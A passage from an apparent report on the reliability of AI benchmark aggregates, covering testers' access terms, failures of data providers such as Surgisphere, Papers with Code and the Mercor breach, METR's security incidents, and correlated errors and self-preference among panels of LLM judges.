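Mercor, another supplier of training data, also publishes benchmarks. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a test that the company ran before the model launched. Fable 5 scored 65.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks may happen to suit Anthropic's models.

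### Terms of access

A developer can also affect which test results are available by setting terms that some testers cannot accept. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires companies to retain no data from its semi-private tasks, which it sends to models through their APIs but does not publish. It therefore declined to run its verified tests at launch and said it would post results if it could test without Anthropic keeping the questions.

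Other testers went ahead, including Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluated the model before release and ranked it first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9. That score counts the answers that Opus 4.8 gave when the filters intervened. An aggregator that averaged the scores available at launch would have left out ARC Prize's tests because of their strict privacy rules. Retention terms can therefore shift an average away from the tests best protected against contamination.

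The gap was partly temporary. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has scores on all three, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The page does not state when or on what terms ARC Prize ran the Fable 5 tests. ARC Prize's current policy still requires zero data retention, so Anthropic presumably made an exception. But ARC Prize does not apply all its rules strictly, since every Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000 despite the policy's $10,000 cap on each semi-private run.

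ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to run ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. With the standard harness, Astra scored 8 points higher at maximum effort than at high effort, so Opus 5's 30.2% may understate its best performance.

Testers may also need a developer's permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. In return, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and test a "railfree" version, which gave it evidence that ordinary customers cannot get. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its report, but readers don't know whether OpenAI changed anything in it.

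## Surgisphere, Papers with Code and Mercor: failures of data providers

Test makers and leaderboards often get their data from other organisations, whose failures can spread to every aggregate that uses the data. The company Surgisphere supplied medical data that nobody could verify. Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, closed. Attackers broke into Mercor, which sells training data and makes benchmarks. The Surgisphere case did not involve AI, but it is well documented from first publication to retraction.

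### Surgisphere, a comparison from medicine

Surgisphere was a small American company that claimed to collect patient records from hundreds of hospitals worldwide. In May 2020 Mehra and colleagues published two papers on COVID-19 based on its database. *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19*, in the New England Journal of Medicine, covered 8,910 patients and found no sign that common blood-pressure drugs increased the risk of death. *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, in The Lancet, covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and reported that those who took either malaria drug, alone or with an antibiotic, had a 34 to 45% higher risk of death.

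The Lancet paper appeared on 22 May. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

Outsiders soon noticed that the paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official national count was 67. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly assigned an Asian hospital to Australia, and The Lancet printed a correction. But hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney told the Guardian that they had never heard of the database. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter pointing out that the patients' health and habits barely differed between continents, and that the paper did not name the hospitals or provide the data.

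Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was an author of both papers. His Lancet co-authors commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with hospitals. Both journals retracted the papers on 4 June, formally because the authors could not vouch for the data. No outsider has established how many of the records, if any, were real.

The two papers appeared in different journals and studied different drugs, but they were correlated sources because they shared a database. A preprint (a paper released before peer review) on the antiparasitic drug ivermectin was correlated with them too, because it also used Surgisphere data. It reported a death rate of 1.4% with the drug and 8.5% without it, and later disappeared from the site that hosted it.

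### Ivermectin with and without the suspect trials

Ivermectin's reputation as a COVID-19 treatment also rested on meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill et al., 2021) pooled 11 trials that reported deaths. In these trials, 35 of the 1,064 patients who took ivermectin died, compared with 93 of the 1,063 in the control groups. The pooled risk ratio, the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.77). A reader could reasonably have concluded that ivermectin more than halved the risk of death.

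One of the most influential trials, an Egyptian preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues, reported about 90% fewer deaths with ivermectin. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed copied passages in the text and then obtained the individual patient records. Most of the deaths had occurred before the trial's stated start date, and at least 79 records appeared to be copies of others. Research Square, which hosted the preprint, withdrew it in July 2021.

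Hill and colleagues then revised their analysis and excluded every trial at high risk of bias.

| Analysis by Hill and colleagues | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the suspect trials | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Revised, without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 |

The estimated reduction in deaths fell from 56% to 10%, and the new interval includes zero effect. The revision excluded weak trials as well as possibly fraudulent ones and also updated the evidence, so this is not a pure leave-one-out comparison.

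Another meta-analysis, *Ivermectin for Prevention and Treatment of COVID-19 Infection* (Bryant et al., 2021), had seemed to confirm the original result. It pooled 15 trials and got a risk ratio of 0.38. But it too had included the Egyptian trial, along with several others that Hill and colleagues used, so the agreement showed mainly that both teams had pooled much the same evidence.

The published tables contained only totals and averages, so neither team could have found the copied records in them. *The lesson of ivermectin* (Lawrence et al., 2021) therefore proposed that meta-analysts request and inspect anonymised individual patient data for every trial. Meta-analysts should treat a trial as being at high risk of bias, or exclude it, if its authors will not provide the data.

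There is good evidence that individual records help reviewers detect false data. The anaesthetist John Carlisle examined trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia and judged that 44% of those with individual data contained false data, compared with 2% of those without. Some of this gap probably reflects which authors the journal asked for records. But the gap is so large that the trials without individual data are much more likely to have undetected faults than to be cleaner.

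The proposal also has drawbacks. Patients' records are sensitive even without names, some countries restrict sharing them, and excluding every trial that doesn't provide them would discard sound trials too. A fraudster can also invent individual records, although hundreds of plausible rows are harder to fake than one table of averages. AI evaluators rarely face the privacy problem, since a model's answers to test questions usually contain no personal data. They withhold records mainly to keep the questions secret.

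### Papers with Code and its conflicting counts

Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked published results on thousands of benchmarks. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the company promised at the time that the site would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". Users began getting error messages on 24 and 25 July 2025, and Meta gave no notice of a closure. Within days, the site's address redirected to Hugging Face's page of trending papers.

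Published counts of what Papers with Code contained differ widely. Coursera, an online education company, cites a blog post by Stojnic. Codesota gives figures for what it calls the site's peak, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* lists the size of each surviving file.

| Source of the count | Papers | Links to code | Leaderboards | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojnic, cited by Coursera | over 18,000 | not given | 1,500 | not given |
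| Codesota | 79,817 | 79,817 | 9,327 | 5,628 |
| Hugging Face archive | 576,000 | 300,000 | 2,250 tables | 15,000 |

Most of the differences probably come from dates and definitions. Stojnic's figures are the lowest and look like a count from the site's early years. Codesota's figures cannot be the peak, because the archive has nearly three times as many datasets. Codesota also gives 79,817 as the number of papers in one place and as the number of links in another. Both can be right only if it counted papers with code and exactly one link for each.

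The archive's total for papers includes papers without code. Its total for links counts pairs of papers and software projects, so a paper with three projects counts three times. Each evaluation table covers a task, such as image classification, and can contain leaderboards for several datasets, which may explain why evaluation tables are the only category where the archive seems smaller. An average of about four leaderboards per table would match Codesota's figure of 9,327. The archive is the best evidence of what existed at the end, since anyone can download the files and count the rows.

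### What survived and what the revival restores

Much of the data survived, including abstracts, links, descriptions of methods and datasets, and tables of results. But after the closure, researchers could no longer look up the best published result on a benchmark and go straight to the code, and nobody could add new results.

This affected research as well as everyday use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) used Papers with Code to study which datasets researchers relied on, and found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) used data derived mainly from the site to track progress on 3,765 benchmarks. Both studies' findings remain valid for the years they cover, but nobody can use the same source to extend them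 past July 2025.

Hugging Face began a revival of Papers with Code in May 2026. Rogge (2026) writes in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search on Papers* that it is meant to help people find the best results in each field and the code and data behind a paper. The new site has leaderboards again, a search engine and a command-line tool that AI agents can use. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026), the search covers more than 110,000 papers. That is about a fifth of the number in the archive, and some must be newer than the archive, so the revival does not yet replace the old collection.

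The new leaderboards are also compiled differently. On the old site, software suggested results from papers' tables and people checked them. The checks mattered because in 2020 that software scored only 25.8 out of 100 on one test of finding results, up from a previous best of 7.5. At the revival's launch, AI agents extracted the results and Rogge checked them, starting with a small number of prominent papers. Today's agents are far better than the 2020 software, but a researcher who joins the old and new tables into one series should still check whether a jump in 2026 reflects better models or a different way of collecting scores.

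Codesota has a conflict of interest because it offers itself as the successor to Papers with Code. Its page dates from April 2026, a month before the site's revival, and describes the leaderboards as "gone". It also directs readers who want language-model results to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had stopped taking submissions 13 months earlier. That leaderboard's address still works and its old scores are still correct, so a list of links doesn't show that the ranking is out of date.

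### How attackers reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Mercor runs its own APEX benchmarks as well as other organisations' tests. Felicis, which also invested in the Arena, led Mercor's $350 million funding round in October 2025.

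The attack began with other companies' software, including LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the likely starting point was Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in preparing its releases. The attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The malware searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

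The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM had 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes on average. The number of infected machines was probably much lower, because many programs are set to install a specific older version. Even so, Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the malicious release to 27 March. This must be wrong, because the attackers would then have entered Mercor's systems three days before the malware existed. FutureSearch, the AI company that first reported the malware to PyPI, also recorded it on 24 March.

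Mercor told its experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the attackers had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. Removing the malware from PyPI did not end the breach, because stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them. In the notice, Mercor also describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy.

### What the Mercor breach exposed

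Mercor has confirmed only part of what people have claimed about the stolen data.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers downloaded data, including experts' personal information | Mercor | Confirmed |
| They took about four terabytes, including source code, a user database, video interviews and identity documents | The hacking group Lapsus$ and court filings | Mercor has not confirmed the amount or the full contents |
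| The breach affected more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit against Mercor | Allegation |
| They took customers' datasets or details of how customers train models | Press and online reports | Unconfirmed |
| They took secret test questions | No documented claim | No public evidence |

The 939 gigabytes of code, 211 gigabytes of user records and roughly 3,000 gigabytes of videos and documents add up to about four terabytes, but these figures come from the hackers and the court filings, so they do not independently confirm the total. Lapsus$ published samples that, according to Nolan, appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples are evidence that the group had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had everything it advertised.

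The Next Web reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI was investigating but had not stopped its projects. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, although it was in talks to double its valuation. Meta may have paused the work because it knew its data was exposed, or only because it could not rule this out.

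Mercor's notice does not mention customers' data or test questions. The omission is weak evidence that they were safe, because the notice went to individual experts and covered their personal information. Mercor would normally inform corporate customers privately.

The question hardly matters for one prominent benchmark, APEX-Agents. Mercor released its 480 tasks and 33 simulated workplaces under an open licence, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. The benchmark came out in January, two months before the breach, so developers could already train on the tasks without using stolen data. Epoch AI lists the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* gives results from the company's own version, but the benchmark is not among the nine components of the Intelligence Index described earlier.

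It is less certain whether private material leaked. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks for APEX-Agents, half the number that Epoch AI gives, and does not explain the difference. If Mercor has replaced some public tasks with private ones, the private tasks could have leaked. Any test questions that Mercor's experts wrote for a customer could also have leaked, and the finished benchmark might carry only the customer's name. A serious developer has strong legal reasons not to train on stolen questions, but if the questions leaked publicly, they could enter its training data unnoticed as part of a large collection of web text.

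### METR's account of its own exposure

METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, has published a much fuller account of its own security. In a report of 31 August, METR (2026) described two incidents that it called near-misses.

The first began in March, when a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI-written app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives a program access to an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. The key worked only for public models, and the AI company had given METR the credits for free.

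METR said it took so long to notice the surge in usage because its normal tests also use large amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. METR was not paying for access, so there was no bill to attract attention, and the key had no spending limit. These conditions are common in AI evaluation, where developers often give testers free access.

In May METR accidentally exposed a way to search the database behind its public transcript viewer, which shows records of what models do during tests, and a bug made it possible to reach unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only data from less sensitive models, but it also included some from the more sensitive category, which covers private models and hidden reasoning. Transcripts often include the task as well as the model's answer, so a leak could also have revealed test questions.

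An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR. Attackers targeting METR at the time had also tried the search function, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read private data. METR took the search function offline when it learned of the attacks, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR's conclusion that nothing sensitive leaked is credible. METR hired outside security consultants, and its report contains embarrassing details it could have left out. But METR chose what to publish, and it made minor wording changes after showing the report to some of the AI companies it works with. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* relies on METR's disclosure, so it is not independent confirmation.

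The incidents also give no reason to distrust METR's published scores, because nobody has shown that the attackers could change results. A breach of confidentiality mainly affects future tests, whose questions may no longer be secret.

### Effects on an aggregate

A standard meta-analysis weights each result by the inverse of its variance, so a false result does more damage when it looks precise. The Surgisphere paper gave a risk ratio of 1.34 for hydroxychloroquine alone, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 1.46. RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in Britain, later found a ratio of 1.09, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.23, which is compatible with no effect. Pooling the two results would have given Surgisphere 65% of the weight and produced a combined ratio of 1.24, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.33. The false data would have made an inconclusive result look like strong evidence of harm.

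The two results differ by 2.7 standard errors, so a consistency check would have flagged the disagreement. It would not have shown which source was false, and a rule of keeping the more precise result would have kept Surgisphere and discarded RECOVERY. The audit identified Surgisphere as the false source.

When a provider disappears, its old values remain correct, but it supplies none for new models. Suppose an index averages five benchmarks and an easy one shuts down. An older model scored 80 on the easy test and 50 on each of the others, for an average of 56. A newer model scores 54 on each of the other four. If the index averages whatever scores are available, the newer model gets 54 and ranks below the older one, although it did better on every test they both took. Counting the missing score as zero lowers the newer model's average to about 43. Comparing the two only on the four shared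 tests gives the right order, 54 to 50. An archive preserves the old scores, but the missing score can be obtained only if the test itself also survives and someone can run it.

A breach may make several scores doubtful at once, even if it changes none of them. Suppose five of an index's ten equally weighted benchmarks depend on outside suppliers, each supplier has a 10% chance of a leak, and a leak adds 8 points to a model's score on each affected benchmark. Leaks then inflate the index by an expected 0.4 points, whether the five benchmarks have separate suppliers or share one.

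However, the risk is distributed differently. With five suppliers whose leaks are independent, there is a 41% chance of at least one leak, but each leak adds only 0.8 points to the index, and the chance that all five leak is 1 in 100,000. With one shared supplier, there is a 10% chance that the index rises by 4 points, which is enough to change the leader in a close ranking.

After a breach like Mercor's, an aggregator can run a leave-one-origin-out test, recomputing its ranking without the supplier's benchmarks, before anyone knows whether questions leaked. If the order stays the same, a leak from those benchmarks cannot have determined it. The test can miss benchmarks that the supplier worked on but a customer published under its own name.

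## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Language models known as AI judges mark many of the answers behind current AI scores, so an aggregate can also include their errors. Some judges compare an answer with an official one, some score it against a rubric (a list of criteria), and some pick the better of two answers. AI judges cost far less than human experts, but they have biases, such as favouring long answers or whichever answer comes first. Evaluators therefore often pool several judges from different companies, hoping that the biases cancel out.

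### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose nine judges mark answers as right or wrong, and each judge's verdict is correct 80% of the time. The majority is correct when at least five judges are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, which is 0.980.

Now suppose that all nine judges fail together on one item in ten. To keep an accuracy of 80%, each judge must be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the other items. If their errors on those items are independent, the majority is right on 99.9% of them, and its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9%. The panel still beats a single judge by 10 points, but adding more judges could not raise its accuracy above 90%. Any two judges' errors now have a correlation of 0.44, so the effective number of judges is about two.

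Unanimous verdicts lose even more of their value. With independent errors, the nine judges would all be wrong on roughly one item in two million. In the second case, they agree on the right verdict for 31% of items and on the wrong one for 10%, so about a quarter of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) remove this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On average, two models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most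 questions had ten choices, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and between accurate models, even from different companies. The most surprising pair was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3 from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, but a panel that included both would have counted almost the same judge twice.

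Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. The term c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, then

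c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

If two models are each 80% accurate on four-choice questions, their expected agreement if they were independent, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree 78% of the time, κ is (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.37. κ is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models would, and its maximum is 1. Among 130 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

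Both measures correct for accuracy, but neither fully separates flaws in the models from flaws in the questions. They assume that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but two otherwise unrelated models could both pick the same plausible one. Wrong answer keys can distort the results even more, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

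Wrong answer keys inflate apparent agreement most for strong models, which make few real errors. Suppose that 2% of the keys in a four-choice test are wrong, roughly the rate known for MMLU, and that the models' real errors are independent and random. Two models that each score 60% would then seem to agree on 35% of their shared errors. At 80% the figure would be 48%, and at 90% it would be 75%. Wrong keys alone could therefore make better models' mistakes look more similar. They can't explain much of the agreement between weak models, or the match between the Google and Writer models.

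*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 43 kinds of research task, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. In chemistry and physics, the scores of every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8 across tasks. The paper did not correct for difficulty, and the scores would also correlate if some tasks were harder for every model. All four models also made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions about synthesising metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, which is stronger evidence of correlated failure. If each model had independently missed 30% of these questions, the average number missed by all four would be only 0.2. But four questions are a small sample, and one or two may have incorrect answer keys.

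### Panels compared with human labels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors (the phi coefficient, with each answer scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right) averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

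The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the panel was right on 94%. The real judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent votes, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

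Phi accounts for each judge's error rate but not for how hard each item is. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by grouping items according to how much the human labellers disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%. However, items that divide people are not necessarily hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the gap.

Kohli also deliberately included many items that people disagreed about, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labellers. This comparison favours people because the answer most of them chose was counted as correct, so most of them could never be wrong on the same item.

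Newer judges have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna (which marks three components of the Intelligence Index), Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human labels on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion. They also tested Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning, to see whether a different design would make different mistakes.

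On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% based on how often each model gave that verdict on other answers with the same criterion and human label. This baseline accounts for agreement due only to all the judges being strict. But several people had rated the answers behind 72 of these errors, and they disagreed on 62, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. Across all of Jev's errors on graded scales, agreement exceeded the baseline by less, 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset.

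When judges make the same mistakes, combining their scores corrects few of them. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked about 1,000 answers and made 154, 159 and 169 errors. Averaging their scores gave 156 errors. All three models were wrong on 89 answers, compared with about four if their errors had been independent. No rule for combining the scores could fix those 89 without sometimes overruling a unanimous panel. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from its five best judges, and the best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

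These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without human labels. In Kohli's test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random.

### Why judges fail together

The usual explanation for these shared mistakes is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Song and colleagues consider this plausible, but nobody can test it directly on commercial models because companies keep their training data secret.

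Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier Rao and Callison-Burch tested, learned partly from labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna. The three language models repeated 87% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. The share was higher for Jev, whose training data is undisclosed, so the comparison does not show how much distillation contributed. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer to limit this effect, but developers can also train on rivals' outputs.

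Judges can also share instructions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the financial limits that lenders impose. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had found one, and they found a limit in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. The 16 misses came from rules common to all four systems, such as which passages the software selected and which kinds of clause the prompt requested. In none of these cases had the systems received the clause and overlooked it, so swapping one model for another would not have fixed the errors.

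Missing instructions may have the same effect. On a set of essays by English learners, human raters gave 36% of their marks in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models gave at most 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric left out, but they have not tested this by adding those conventions to the rubric.

### Favouring related models

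A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers more highly than they deserve. Family preference is the same bias toward models from the judge's own series. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model trained on text that the judge, or a relative of it, wrote. In the earlier simulation of two data companies, for example, Claude as judge preferred the model trained on Claude's answers.

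A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from quality by having four families of open models judge one another in 9,312 comparisons. Compared with the other three judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Looking only at each judge's own scores would make Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi neutral, because Qwen gave its own family 16 points more than it gave the others on average, and Yi gave its own slightly less. Across the four families, the bias relative to other judges ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

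Familiarity may partly explain why the judges preferred text from their own model family. That text was easier for them to predict, and controlling for this removed 61% of the estimated preference. This statistical association does not prove that familiarity caused the bias.

Some earlier reports of self-preference were probably exaggerated. Judges tend to choose badly on questions they cannot answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how often a judge picked its own wrong answer with how often it picked another model's wrong answer. Only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant.

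Evidence of self-preference in recent models is mixed. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims on 20 models, and self-preference was one of only three effects that had become stronger. They reran the original experiments, so any failure to correct for answer quality in the originals would also affect the new results. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful self-preference when three judges marked short answers in English and Kiswahili. It checked whether a judge was more likely to accept an answer that both others rejected when the answer came from a model made by the judge's own company. Marking short factual answers depends less on taste than marking essays, which may explain the difference.

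Judges' bias towards their own company's models can have a small effect on a ranking when the panel is mixed. AA-Briefcase, for example, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each favoured its own company by 6.7 points, every model from these companies would gain about 2.2 points of support against an outsider such as DeepSeek. Between evenly matched models, this is about 16 Elo points, or 0.1 points on the Intelligence Index. The bias would matter more with a single judge, or in a ranking based entirely on such votes.

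A judge can also favour a model because both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overrated models weaker than the one supplying the key, because shared errors counted as correct, and underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark 39 models' written answers without a key. Even after they controlled for the models' true accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

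### The disputed MMLU questions

Sometimes the models agree on an answer that differs from the key because the key is wrong. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the official one. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other.

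An earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had covered 34 of the 69 questions. Some of the errors it found were copying mistakes, where the original source gave answer B and MMLU recorded C. Yue and Vance found another 29 wrong keys among the remaining 35 questions and left six unresolved. Even if the models were wrong on all six, their shared answer was right in 61 of 69 cases, or 88%.

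When all 12 models disagree with an MMLU answer key, that is a reliable sign that the key is wrong, but this test misses most wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that the earlier review had corrected, and all 12 models disagreed with only 34 of these. Ordinary mistakes could explain the other 51. If each model independently had a 93% chance of answering correctly, all 12 would be right only 42% of the time, close to the observed 40%. Memorised answer keys are another possible cause.

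### When agreement is evidence

When all the models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the probability that the models are right is a/(a + b), where a is the share of questions on which the key is wrong and every model is right, and b is the share on which every model gives the same wrong answer and it differs from the key. On MMLU, a is 61 out of 5,406 and b is at most 8 out of 5,406. The models rarely all make the same mistake there, so when they agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is usually wrong.

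On harder tests, b can be much larger. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On MedXpertQA, the hardest, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers differed from the answer key. These conflicts made up 23% of the test. Even if the key was wrong on 5% of the test's questions and the unanimous answer was right on all of them, it would be right in only 22% of the conflicts. On the three easier tests, 13 to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong.

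*From Small to Large* (2026) identified 94 medical questions on which at least eight of 12 models agreed on an answer that the answer key marked wrong. An audit found a fault in 59 of these questions (63%) and upheld the models' answer in 45 (48%). Claude Opus 5.5 did the first review without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each of the key's answers. Because the audit relied on language models, the reviewers may have shared some of the 12 models' mistakes. Removing every question the audit faulted, including those outside the 94, raised all the scores by two to three points but barely changed the ranking.

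Agreement is therefore strong evidence on questions where the models are usually right and rarely fail together, as long as they have not memorised the answer key or followed the same faulty instructions. On questions at the limit of their ability, it is better to treat agreement as a reason to check the item. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) does this with 134 questions about images on which every usable model answer contradicted the label. It treats them only as candidates for correction, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time.

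### Testing the remedies

Mixing model families helps less than might be expected. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Part of the drop came from having fewer judges, but each of the three most correlated pairs in the full panel combined judges from different companies. Mixing is more useful against favouritism. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

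Asking the same model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of identical Qwen3 judges, so five votes were equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes. In Kohli's test, asking judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In *SLMJury*, no debate between judges outperformed its strongest member.

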